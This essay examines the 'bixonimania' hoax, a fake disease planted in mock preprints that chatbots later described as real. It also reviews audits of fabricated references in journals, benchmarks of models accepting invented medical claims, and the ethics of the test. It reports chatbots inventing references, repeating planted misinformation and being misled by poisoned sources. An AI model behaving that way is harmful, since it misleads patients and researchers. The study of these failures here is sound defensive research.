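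Even when a language model cites a real paper, it tends to get details wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from medical papers with one reference missing and asked them to supply it without web search. GPT-4o named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its answers, but listed the authors correctly in only 29.8% of those, or about 14% of all its answers. Typically, a model got the first author right and made up the others.

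The Cureus entry gives all three of the trial paper's listed authors in the right order, with the correct title, year and address. Most models in use in 2024 were trained on data collected before the paper appeared in May, so the reference almost certainly came from a live page. A chatbot with search could have found that page, but so could a Google search for "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation", which make up most of the title. Preprints.org also offers a ready-made citation to copy.

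Banchhor and colleagues could have written the sentence after reading only the trial paper's abstract. The abstract calls bixonimania "recently identified", describes it as periorbital hyperpigmentation, and says that researchers hypothesise a link with blue light. They needed only to change "recently identified" to "emerging" and drop the hypothesis. An author could have done that quickly, as could a chatbot asked to summarise the abstract.

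It is also possible that one of the authors skimmed part of the paper and missed the warnings that its contents were made up. Someone who reached the jokes in the funding statement would have been much less likely to cite it.

The manuscript's history could narrow this down. If the sentence was missing from the version first submitted to Cureus, the authors added it during review, perhaps because someone had asked for a source on blue light. The notice doesn't include this history. Either way, the reference also got past the journal's checks. Cureus says in *Research Integrity in the Cureus Journal of Medical Science* that every manuscript goes through several rounds of review by editors, peer reviewers and advisers.

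Tangermann reports that Osmanovic Thunström told Nature it was worrying to see "major claims" pass through peer review unchallenged. But in this article, a study of 250 patients, bixonimania was a minor claim, made in an aside about blue light. It probably got through partly because the reviewers had more obvious things to check.

### How common false references have become

Two large audits have counted references to papers that do not exist. One, published as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026, used an automated system to check references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles (University of Eastern Finland, *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*). The other, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also covers three preprint servers.

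| | The Lancet audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.5 million, from January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million verified | 111 million |
| What they counted | Individual references found in no database | The rise in unmatched titles since the spread of chatbots |
| Result | 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers | About 146,932 in 2025 alone |

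The results differ so much mainly because the methods differ. Practical Neurology notes that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many false references its detection system missed. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the system's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of its detections was a false alarm.

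Zhao and colleagues do not try to decide which individual references are false. Some titles failed to match any known work even before chatbots, because of typing errors or obscure sources. If a month's papers contain *n* references, a share *u* of them unmatched, and the share before chatbots was *u*₀, the estimate is roughly

*n*(*u* − *u*₀)

By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. This method catches more, but it relies on attributing the whole excess to AI. That is reasonable given the timing and the higher rates in papers with signs of AI writing, though Zhao and colleagues did not observe anyone using a chatbot.

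The audits all show false references rising steeply from the middle of 2024. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the Lancet audit's rates as one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Other fields show the same trend. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with false references at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that false references in one conference's proceedings rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

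Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the Lancet audit, started it after a journal editor found a false reference in one of his commentaries. He told the Chinese journalist Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish the text and had checked all the references, but had missed the false one the chatbot added.

The problem may since have eased. Hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", according to a November 2026 headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), but the published counts cannot yet confirm this. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to Topaz, so the last papers in the audit reflect the tools of 2025. Without web search, the five 2026 models that Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested still invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus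 4.8 invented the fewest, 10.2%, but declined to answer about half the time.

Neither audit would have counted the bixonimania reference as false, because the trial paper existed. Software that compares titles with databases would have found the paper at the stated address and accepted the reference, so somebody had to open the paper to catch the problem. Zhao and colleagues make a related point when they call invented titles the most detectable form of false reference.

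### How a citation could convince the next chatbot

Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus article made the chatbots more confident that bixonimania was real. This would be a loop in which a chatbot or search engine shows an author the planted paper, the author cites it in a journal, and the next chatbot finds or trains on the journal article and treats the disease as better established.

The Cureus article would be a more persuasive source than the planted texts. It describes 250 real patients, its full text is on PubMed Central, and it lacks the hoax's warnings. A chatbot that retrieved the trial paper might notice the phrase "made-up individuals". The Cureus article presents the disease in a serious sentence, and the only clues to the hoax are the disease's name and the "r-BS" in the reference list.

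Nobody has shown that the loop happened with bixonimania. It is not known whether a chatbot led the authors to the paper, and Osmanovic Thunström does not compare chatbots' answers before and after November 2024. ChatGPT's description of the disease as a "proposed subtype" in 2026 resembles the phrase in Cureus, but the Medium posts reportedly also called it a form of periorbital melanosis, so the wording could have come from either. In March 2026, before the article was retracted, ChatGPT at least once called the disease probably made up.

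A fairly simple experiment could test whether the Cureus article makes a model more likely to describe bixonimania as real. Researchers would give the model the trial paper, first alone and then with the Cureus article, and compare how often it described the disease as real.

There is better evidence that false references spread among published papers. The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles have already cited some of the false references in the Lancet audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in several papers' reference lists. An author who looks up such a reference may find the entry and take it as confirmation that the publication exists.

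Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn today's false references from the same papers, but they did not test this. The study by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence against it. In 50 of the study's passages, the missing reference was one the researchers had previously identified as fabricated in a published paper. If the models had absorbed those fabrications, they should sometimes have repeated them, but they rarely did and mostly made up new references. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

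A loop is still possible for bixonimania. An invented reference may appear only once, in a list of fifty, whereas a new disease name has its own sentence and no other meaning to be confused with. The models in that test also had no web search, which is the easiest way for a chatbot to find the Cureus article.

### What the retraction changes for a chatbot

A retraction does not remove the sentence from models that have already trained on it. It can help a chatbot that searches the web, but only if the chatbot finds the notice and connects it with the article. Cureus published the notice as a separate document with its own DOI. The notice refers to "a fictitious disease" without using the word "bixonimania", so a search for that word could easily return the article without the notice.

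It is unknown whether chatbots took this retraction into account. ChatGPT gave Nature its two conflicting answers before the retraction, and any correct answer since April 2026 could have come from the news coverage. Most papers with false references have no retraction notice. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that the Lancet audit identified. Topaz told ThePrint that most people wrongly assume someone is checking.

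### Tin Man syndrome

An earlier medical joke got further into a journal than bixonimania did, apparently without a chatbot's help. In 2015 an April Fools' paper described "Tin Man syndrome", or ectopia cordis interna. Ten years later the journal Medicine published a case report of a healthy young man who supposedly had the same condition, with his heart in his abdomen. Readers recognised images from the joke paper, and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, wrote about the report on 15 August 2025.

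Medicine retracted the report a week later, along with five others that shared authors with it. The journal said it did so because the authors could not provide documents to support the case. The corresponding author, Ashraf Basalilah, first defended the report and then admitted that the case was not real. He told Retraction Watch that someone without medical training had supplied the details as a trap to destroy his career, and that none of the authors had treated the patient. He stood by the other five papers. In an email to him (2025), the editor Megan Larkin raised doubts about those too, noting among other things that she could not confirm some authors' affiliations from public records.

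The Cureus paper mentioned the invented disease in only one sentence, and its patients were apparently real. The Tin Man case report in Medicine was entirely about an invented condition and claimed that a man had it. Peer review failed in both cases, and both retractions followed attention from journalists. Retraction Watch reports that nobody had cited the Tin Man report, so there is no sign that it started a citation loop.

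### Why people trust the wrong sources

Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, social scientists at the University of Cambridge, use bixonimania to argue that people judge credibility by misleading signals. Their article, which the vaccine alliance Gavi republished as *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, describes a Cambridge Festival event where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two dishonest presenters were an actor posing as a climate researcher and a real researcher who had falsified her results.

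The two honest presenters got the most votes. One had described radio broadcasts that saved lives, and an audience member thought her data "too good to be true". The other was an astrophysicist who studied galactic archaeology, which uses the chemistry of old stars to trace the history of the Milky Way. Someone thought the field's name was "too cool" to be real. The researcher with the false results convinced people partly by talking about her personal connection to the work.

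This was a public event with four speakers, and the audience knew that somebody was lying. Authors looking for a reference normally have no such warning, so the votes are weak evidence of how often scientists are deceived. But they illustrate a weakness in one of Osmanovic Thunström's safeguards. She expected an absurd name to put people off, but real fields and diseases can have absurd names too, so people who judge by how a name sounds will reject some real ones and accept some invented ones.

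Goodman and Rashid blame an education system that favours mathematics and science over the critical thinking taught in the humanities. Their event did not test this because it did not compare people with different training. Their other advice is easier to apply to the Cureus article. The audience had to judge four strangers in a few minutes, but the article's authors and reviewers had an address that led to the paper and could have checked it.

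## How often do chatbots accept invented medical claims in controlled tests?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, language models accepted invented medical claims at rates ranging from a few per cent to more than 80%. The rate depended on the model and the wording of the question. Models did fairly well when researchers asked whether something existed, and much worse when the question assumed that it did. None of the tests measured the rate in ordinary conversations, because most of the researchers were trying to mislead the models.

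### Where the false claim comes from

Researchers and journalists use "hallucination" for several failures, so percentages from different studies are easy to mix up. A chatbot may repeat a claim from a planted source, as Perplexity did when it gave the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000. It may accept a false premise in the user's question, such as a made-up disease in a patient's history. Or it may invent something unprompted, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper.

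The difference matters because a remedy for one failure can cause another. Live search can correct a false premise or an invented reference if it finds good pages, but it also lets planted text into answers. The question "What is bixonimania?" can involve two failures, because it contains a false premise and a chatbot that searches for the word may find planted text that supports it.

Guerra and Chen and their colleagues measured how often chatbots repeat claims from planted sources. Most of the studies below instead put the false claim in the question.

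### One invented detail in each case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025) and had physicians check them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. These included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a disease called Casper-Lew Syndrome, according to HealthDay (2025). The team gave the cases to six models under three test conditions and collected 5,400 answers.

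An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it. A model could therefore pass by ignoring the fake blood test, without noticing that it was fake.

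On average, the models failed in 66% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, failing in 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) did worst, failing in more than 80%. The models failed slightly more often on short versions of the cases than on long ones.

The team also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word instead of picking partly at random. This made no significant difference, so accepting the invented detail was often the model's most probable answer, and most of the errors were not due to chance.

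HealthDay quotes one of the chatbot answers that called Casper-Lew Syndrome "a rare neurological condition" with fever, a stiff neck and headaches, and another that described Helkand Disease as "a rare genetic disorder" of the gut. Copilot likewise called bixonimania "relatively rare" in April 2024.

Osmanovic Thunström's team could have run a similar check by asking about a second disease that it had not planted anywhere. There were no mock papers about Casper-Lew Syndrome or Helkand Disease, but the models still described them confidently. So Copilot could have produced its answer about bixonimania from the question alone. The comparison is inexact because Omar and colleagues tested other models and put the names inside patient cases, which may have suggested some of the symptoms. The comparison also can't explain Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000.

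*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as one that does not mimic real-world use, because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. That is fair, since doctors do not normally make up blood tests. But a false detail can also get into a question through a typing error, a mistake copied from an old record or a misheard word. A patient who had read about bixonimania in the Cureus article could have asked about it in good faith. The 66% is best read as the risk once a false detail is in the question. The study did not measure how often questions contain false details.

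### What a warning can do

In one of the three conditions, Omar and colleagues added a caution to the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, a press release from the team's medical school, calls it a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. But the caution seems to have also told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating, according to a passage that HealthDay quotes from the study.

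The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in the press release that the caution had cut the errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

Every one of the 300 cases contained a fake, so the test could not reveal whether the caution also made models doubt real details that happened to be unfamiliar. This could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose a fraction *f* of the unfamiliar terms in people's questions are invented, and the caution makes a model wrongly reject a real one with probability *d*. With GPT-4o's improvement of 30 percentage points, the caution reduces the total number of errors only if

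0.30*f* > *d*(1 − *f*)

If one unfamiliar term in a hundred is invented, *d* has to be below about 0.3%. This threshold doesn't fully measure the caution's value, because the two errors aren't equally harmful. But people with rare diseases often ask about real names that are unfamiliar, and a test of any warning should include some of these names.

### Asking whether a disease exists and asking what it is

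In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested invented terms on a much larger scale. Their software recombined parts of real terms into more than 60,000 new ones, about half of them medical, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Convulorrhea". It discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. The researchers then asked models whether a term existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was discovered. A model failed if it answered instead of declining. Another AI model scored the responses, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

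The table gives the failure rates for some of the models on a set of roughly 1,000 invented terms from medicine, science and law.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

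When asked whether an invented term existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever said that it did, but it was about twelve times as likely to fail when asked what the term meant. The model evidently had some ability to recognise the fakes, but a small change in the question made it less likely to use it. Similarly, *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models did not reliably resist illogical requests about drugs, even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw.

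Some of the failures in PhantomBench are debatable. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor might well explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug, but a model that did so would have failed. Wholly invented words such as "Convulorrhea" are a better comparison for "bixonimania", because nobody can work out its meaning from its parts.

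For bixonimania, the results suggest that a user who asked "Does bixonimania exist?" was more likely to get a correct answer than one who asked "What is bixonimania?" Such a difference in wording could have been enough to cause ChatGPT to give Nature two opposite answers.

Extra medical training didn't reliably reduce failures. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B failed 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it is based on. But BioMistral 7B, another medical model, failed 76% of the time, compared with 67% for its general counterpart.

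These models answered from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which search the web first, often declined to explain the invented terms, probably because the search found nothing. Osmanovic Thunström's texts removed this protection, because a search for "bixonimania" now returned results. Live search may therefore make a chatbot safer when somebody has just made up a disease in conversation, but less safe when a few planted pages describe the disease.

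Jung and Gonen also compared invented terms with real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented terms correlated fairly strongly with the rate for rare real terms (0.755) and weakly with the rate for common ones (0.322). The models that most often declined to explain invented terms also tended to decline more often when a term was real and common, so part of their good score may reflect a general reluctance to answer, which would not help patients much.

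### Does professional-looking text make it worse?

Omar's group published a second study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The Mount Sinai medical school's own press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, without explaining the difference.

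The researchers took false claims from three sources: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted into each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 cases written by physicians. They presented every claim once in neutral wording and ten times with a faulty argument attached, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalisation. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it noticed the faulty argument.

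Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false claims in discharge notes misled the models more often than those in social media posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it, and several models accepted the advice. Klang concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

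The comparison does not quite establish that, because the notes and the posts differed in content as well as style. Common myths from Reddit have probably attracted many rebuttals, which models also train on. Hardly anyone has written a rebuttal of the advice in the notes to drink cold milk for a bleeding esophagus.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separated the two better. It cites the bixonimania case as an example of how AI systems can make a fabricated claim look credible. The researchers took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added to each a false sentence supporting a wrong answer. They presented the sentence as a plain statement, as the patient's belief, or as an extract from a document such as a guideline or discharge note, and sampled which of these each question got. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the false sentence.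 The attack success rate was the share of these questions that the model then got wrong.

| Apparent origin of the false sentence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Guideline, discharge note or similar | 69.5% |
| None given | 65.2% |
| The patient | 18.5% |

These figures are averages over 11 versions of seven models. Official-looking text misled the models most often, but only by about four percentage points more than a plain statement with no source. The models accepted the claim much less often when it appeared to be the patient's own. They seem to have accepted any flat medical statement by default and rejected it mainly when it came from a layperson.

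How often the models were misled also depended on the type of claim. Invented exceptions to a medical rule misled them 64.1% of the time and false thresholds 60.9%, but conspicuous irrelevant details only 20.9%.

The mock papers about bixonimania resembled the kinds of text that misled the models most, because they were written almost entirely in flat statements, with percentages and named institutions. A worried user's message, such as "I think I have bixonimania", is closer to the bottom row of the table. But the test was easier than the bixonimania hoax in one way, since the models had just given the right answer, whereas no model could have had any information about bixonimania in April 2024.

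In another version of the test, Zhou and colleagues included a supporting sentence for every answer, including the correct one. The average attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. This supports the explanation that the hoax worked because of a data void, in which almost nothing contradicted the false claims.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample of 89 questions. For about one in six, they did not confirm that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added, so some of the apparent failures may have been defensible. The panel also read 89 answers from three strong models and judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, had accepted the false claim and could have caused serious harm. Among cases with a clear falsehood, the share was 45%, so doubtful questions do not account for the result.

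### Ordinary questions and unprompted inventions

In a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, tested chatbots on subjects where misinformation is already common. His team asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and got 250 answers (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mistakenly reports 250 questions.

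Half of the answers were problematic, with 30% of all answers rated "somewhat" problematic and 20%, or about 50, rated "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The Inquirer instead reports that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, which would be only about 25.

The researchers worded many of the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that this may have exaggerated the problem. The researchers also collected the answers in February 2025, 14 months before the study came out.

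Tiller's study is the least relevant of these studies to bixonimania. It covers vaccines and cancer, which have an enormous amount of good evidence and so are the opposite of a data void. If chatbots can go wrong even on these topics, a lack of sources is clearly not the only cause of bad medical answers. But the study can't show how chatbots treat an invented disease.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) allows a comparison between how often the same models accept false premises and how often they invent things unprompted. The study put 100 orthodontics questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, without web search. Forty-five questions contained something invented, such as a type of brace that does not exist, and the other 55 were ordinary.

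Nearly 90% of the 500 answers contained something that the researchers classed as a hallucination. Most of this was references that they could not verify, including some that they could not check because the database request had failed. With a stricter count of references, the share was 74%. Only 13% of the answers contained an error that could have changed a patient's treatment, and these errors were very unevenly spread:

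| Question | Answers | Could have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contained something invented | 225 | 60 (26.7%) |
| Ordinary | 275 | 5 (1.8%) |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because the researchers could record a made-up treatment protocol only where the question contained an invention. Even so, the table is a good reason not to treat all hallucinations alike. The models often invented references without being given a false premise, but most of the dangerous content came in response to questions that contained one. It made little difference whether the invention was the subject of the question or a detail hidden among real ones.

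Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation* tested three chatbots on rosacea, a skin condition that reddens the face, and found that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18% to 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided much of the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

The ranges in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* overlap too much to rank ChatGPT against DeepSeek. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests for the same failure in medical codes by checking whether the codes that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign to hospital notes exist. It argues that even leading models remain prone to inventing codes.

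Unprompted invention has little to do with bixonimania itself, because people invented the disease.

### Are newer models better?

OpenAI responded to the bixonimania story by saying that its newer models had improved. None of these studies tested that claim by giving an old and a new ChatGPT model the same invented diseases. GPT-4o's 53% in the 2025 study and GPT-5.4's 36% in MedMisBench are not directly comparable, because one test used invented details in patient cases and the other used false hints in exam questions.

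MedMisBench tested the newest mainstream models of the group. Google and Anthropic released theirs in February and March 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Zhou and colleagues ran the four commercial models with two amounts of reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers). The table gives the attack success rates for a single false sentence.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
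|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly and made both Gemini models worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the unaltered questions, 83.5%, but its score fell to 29.9% when the false sentences were added. A company can therefore be right that its model gives more accurate medical answers even if the model is still easy to mislead.

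GPT-5.4 did much better when it also saw support for the correct answer. With that support and more reasoning, it abandoned only 4.2% of its correct answers. Search also helped. On a set of very difficult questions, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.5% to 16.1%, although the rate for Flash-Lite was still 40.7% with search. Both results depend on good information being available.

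A warning that the added text might be false lowered the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B by 10 to 14 percentage points. The drop in the 2025 study was larger, at 22 points, but the tests differ.

Allaf and Ozcan put the same questions to five older and newer models, though the models came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42% of its answers to questions with an invented element, the highest rate of the five, while Llama 3.3 did so in 9%. Under the stricter count, 50% of Claude's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 78% of GPT-4o's. The models were much closer on errors that could have changed treatment, at 10% to 16%, and no two differed reliably. With 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

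Larger models are not always better at rejecting invented terms. In PhantomBench, Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of them, compared with 26% for the smaller 8B version.

The results support a modest version of the companies' claim. Some newer models express more doubt and invent fewer references, and GPT-5.4 is hard to mislead when it is given the correct information. But a single unsupported falsehood still changed more than a third of its correct answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six days before ChatGPT gave Nature the first of two contradictory answers about bixonimania, but the press accounts do not name the model that produced them. All three companies have since released newer models. A fair test of those would mix newly invented diseases with real rare ones, because any model can now look up bixonimania.

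## Was it right to plant a fake disease?

The first six weeks of the hoax are much easier to defend than the two years that followed. By the end of April 2024, four chatbots had described bixonimania as real, and probably very few people outside the team had heard of it. The team then posted the trial paper, which the Cureus article later cited, and it stayed online for 23 months.

### The precautions and whom they protected

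Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that her team talked to physicians, patients and "everyone who could possibly be of use" in making the test less damaging. She also worked closely with an ethics consultant, according to QOSHE's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* (2026). She invented a mild disease with an absurd name, mentioned it in only a few places and filled the papers with signs that they were fake.

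Neither account names the people she consulted or describes their advice. It would help to know whether any of them asked when the papers would come down, or what the team would do if a real researcher cited one.

The jokes could protect only people who read the papers properly, not the careless readers who needed protection. Osmanovic Thunström wanted the texts to get past those careless readers, and told Scientific American that they had to look credible to "a human eye that wouldn't care to look deeply into it". This weakens the claim that the jokes were a safeguard.

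Choosing a mild disease helped more. Nobody would take a dangerous drug or have surgery for pink eyelids. The remaining risk was that a person with something worse would accept the diagnosis and wait. The detector paper claims that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, and a bacterial infection of the eyelid can get much worse in that time. Suppose a thousand people had received the diagnosis, one in fifty had an infection that needed prompt treatment, and one in ten of those tried the glasses first. Two people would then have gone without prompt treatment. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may well have been lower, since the disease came up late in Osmanovic Thunström's own conversation and Gemini told people to see an ophthalmologist.

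### Did an ethics board review it?

There is no public evidence that an ethics board reviewed the experiment. Osmanovic Thunström's interview and the press accounts mention a consultant and informal conversations, but no application to a board and no approval. Unlike a board, which can usually refuse permission, a consultant can only advise a research team.

The team may not have needed permission. Swedish law requires ethical review for research that uses sensitive personal data, intervenes physically on a person, or uses a method that is meant to affect a person physically or mentally or that carries an obvious risk of harming them. The team members asked the questions themselves and collected the answers from software, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the study had no human subjects. But the team also put false medical information where strangers might receive it, and the law's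 categories don't fit that well.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social challenge study" for research that deliberately exposes people or online communities to risks such as deception or misinformation. In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a germ under controlled conditions. The paper does not discuss bixonimania, but the experiment fits its definition of a social challenge study.

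They suggest adapting the medical rules. Researchers should show that no safer method would teach them as much, use the lowest exposure that still gives a result, watch for effects on people outside the study, and tell people the truth afterwards. An ethics board should approve any study in advance if it deceives people or doesn't get their consent.

By these standards, the bixonimania team limited exposure well, since it used only four texts. It has published no comparison with safer methods and no plan for monitoring how the invented disease spread. Monitoring would have been unusually easy, because almost every result from a free search alert for "bixonimania" would have been a consequence of the hoax.

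### The argument for a live test

A laboratory test can show whether a model treats a planted page as true, but not whether a preprint server will post the page, a search engine will find it, a commercial chatbot will use it and a dermatologist will cite it. All of this happened with bixonimania, although nobody knows whether a chatbot led the dermatologists to the paper. According to Smithsonian magazine, Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not part of the team, called the case "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates".

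The hoax also reached people who would never read a technical study of data poisoning. That is a benefit if it makes some of them check a chatbot's medical advice, but it is not known whether it has.

The test's design weakens this argument. It had no published protocol or error rate, so the result is closer to an anecdote than to an experiment, yet it exposed the public to the risk of a live test. Also asking the chatbots about a second invented disease, one that had not been planted, would have provided much better evidence at the same risk.

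Osmanovic Thunström's account of her purpose has also broadened. She told Scientific American that she wanted a teaching example of how text travels through AI systems. In a LinkedIn post quoted by QOSHE, she wrote that the experiment "was never about exposing LLMs as flawed tools" and that such tools have a place in medicine. She now says the point was that anyone can infiltrate any system, and that researchers should read references from AI before citing them. She admitted that AI summaries of her own papers had once fooled her, and blamed how she had used the tool.

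The lesson about careless citation is useful, but it probably depends a lot on hindsight. When she planted the disease, she expected the mock papers to fail, and the Cureus article did not yet exist. An unexpected discovery can make an experiment more valuable without making the original decision to take the risk any better.

In another post, she wrote that she was worried about "taking the hit for a controversial experiment" and asked readers to consider its "very high guardrails". Named critics of the experiment are hard to find. Reuther, who asked whether the preprints should stay online, did not condemn it and was thinking of using it in class.

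### People who had not agreed to take part

Anyone who received a false diagnosis from a chatbot became part of the test without knowing it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to others, so participants have to know about the risks, even low ones. She was talking about a different experiment, but the rule applies to studies in general.

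The best defense of the team is that it could not have asked for consent. Nobody could have known in advance who would ask Copilot about their eyelids, and a public announcement would have given chatbots a page that exposed the hoax. Sen and colleagues accept that researchers may sometimes proceed without consent if getting it is impractical, the risk is small and the public would benefit. But they want an ethics board to review and approve any such decision.

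It was also hard to tell people afterwards that the disease was invented, because only the chatbot companies could have known who had received the diagnosis. There is no sign that they contacted anyone. The closest thing to a general announcement was the news coverage of April 2026, two years after the chatbots' first answers about the disease. Someone who bought glasses for it in 2024 and never read the news may still believe it is real.

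Beliefs of this kind can last. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan that followed people for weeks after a survey containing 18 questions about conspiracy theories. Just answering the survey raised belief in the theories by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions offered a choice between the conspiracy and another explanation. The mock papers also included the truth alongside the falsehood, but the chatbots left it out when they repeated the claims about the disease.

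The companies deserve some of the blame because they chose to let their products answer medical questions using pages that nobody had checked. The summary in the OECD register describes the chatbots as the ones "misleading users". The team was also responsible, because it was testing whether chatbots would repeat the falsehood and could foresee that they might.

In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the social scientist Kevin Munger offers a simpler rule, drawn from nearly a decade of online field experiments. An experiment is ethical if what the researchers do to people is ethical, so they should take only actions they expect to have good consequences. Trying to reduce racist harassment easily meets this standard, but publishing false medical information meets it only if the public lesson counts as one of the consequences. The main disagreement about the hoax is whether that lesson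 should count, since a person who received bad advice in 2024 gained nothing from what others learned in 2026.

### Two years online

The long exposure is hard to justify. If the team wanted to find out whether chatbots would repeat an invented disease, it had its answer before it submitted the trial paper on 4 May 2024.

Osmanovic Thunström could reply that the team also wanted to test whether chatbots would learn the disease from training data, not only find it through live search. That required leaving the texts online long enough for a crawler to collect them, but they could have been removed afterwards. The team could have checked Common Crawl's index for its pages once the May archive came out in early June, then replaced the papers with a notice explaining the hoax. It could still have tested later models with search switched off, although the results would have been somewhat harder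 to interpret because crawlers would eventually have collected the notice too.

Removing the papers in June might also have kept the disease out of Cureus. Banchhor and colleagues were still collecting data in July and published in November. They may have found the trial paper in May or June, but anyone who followed the reference after the removal would have seen the explanation.

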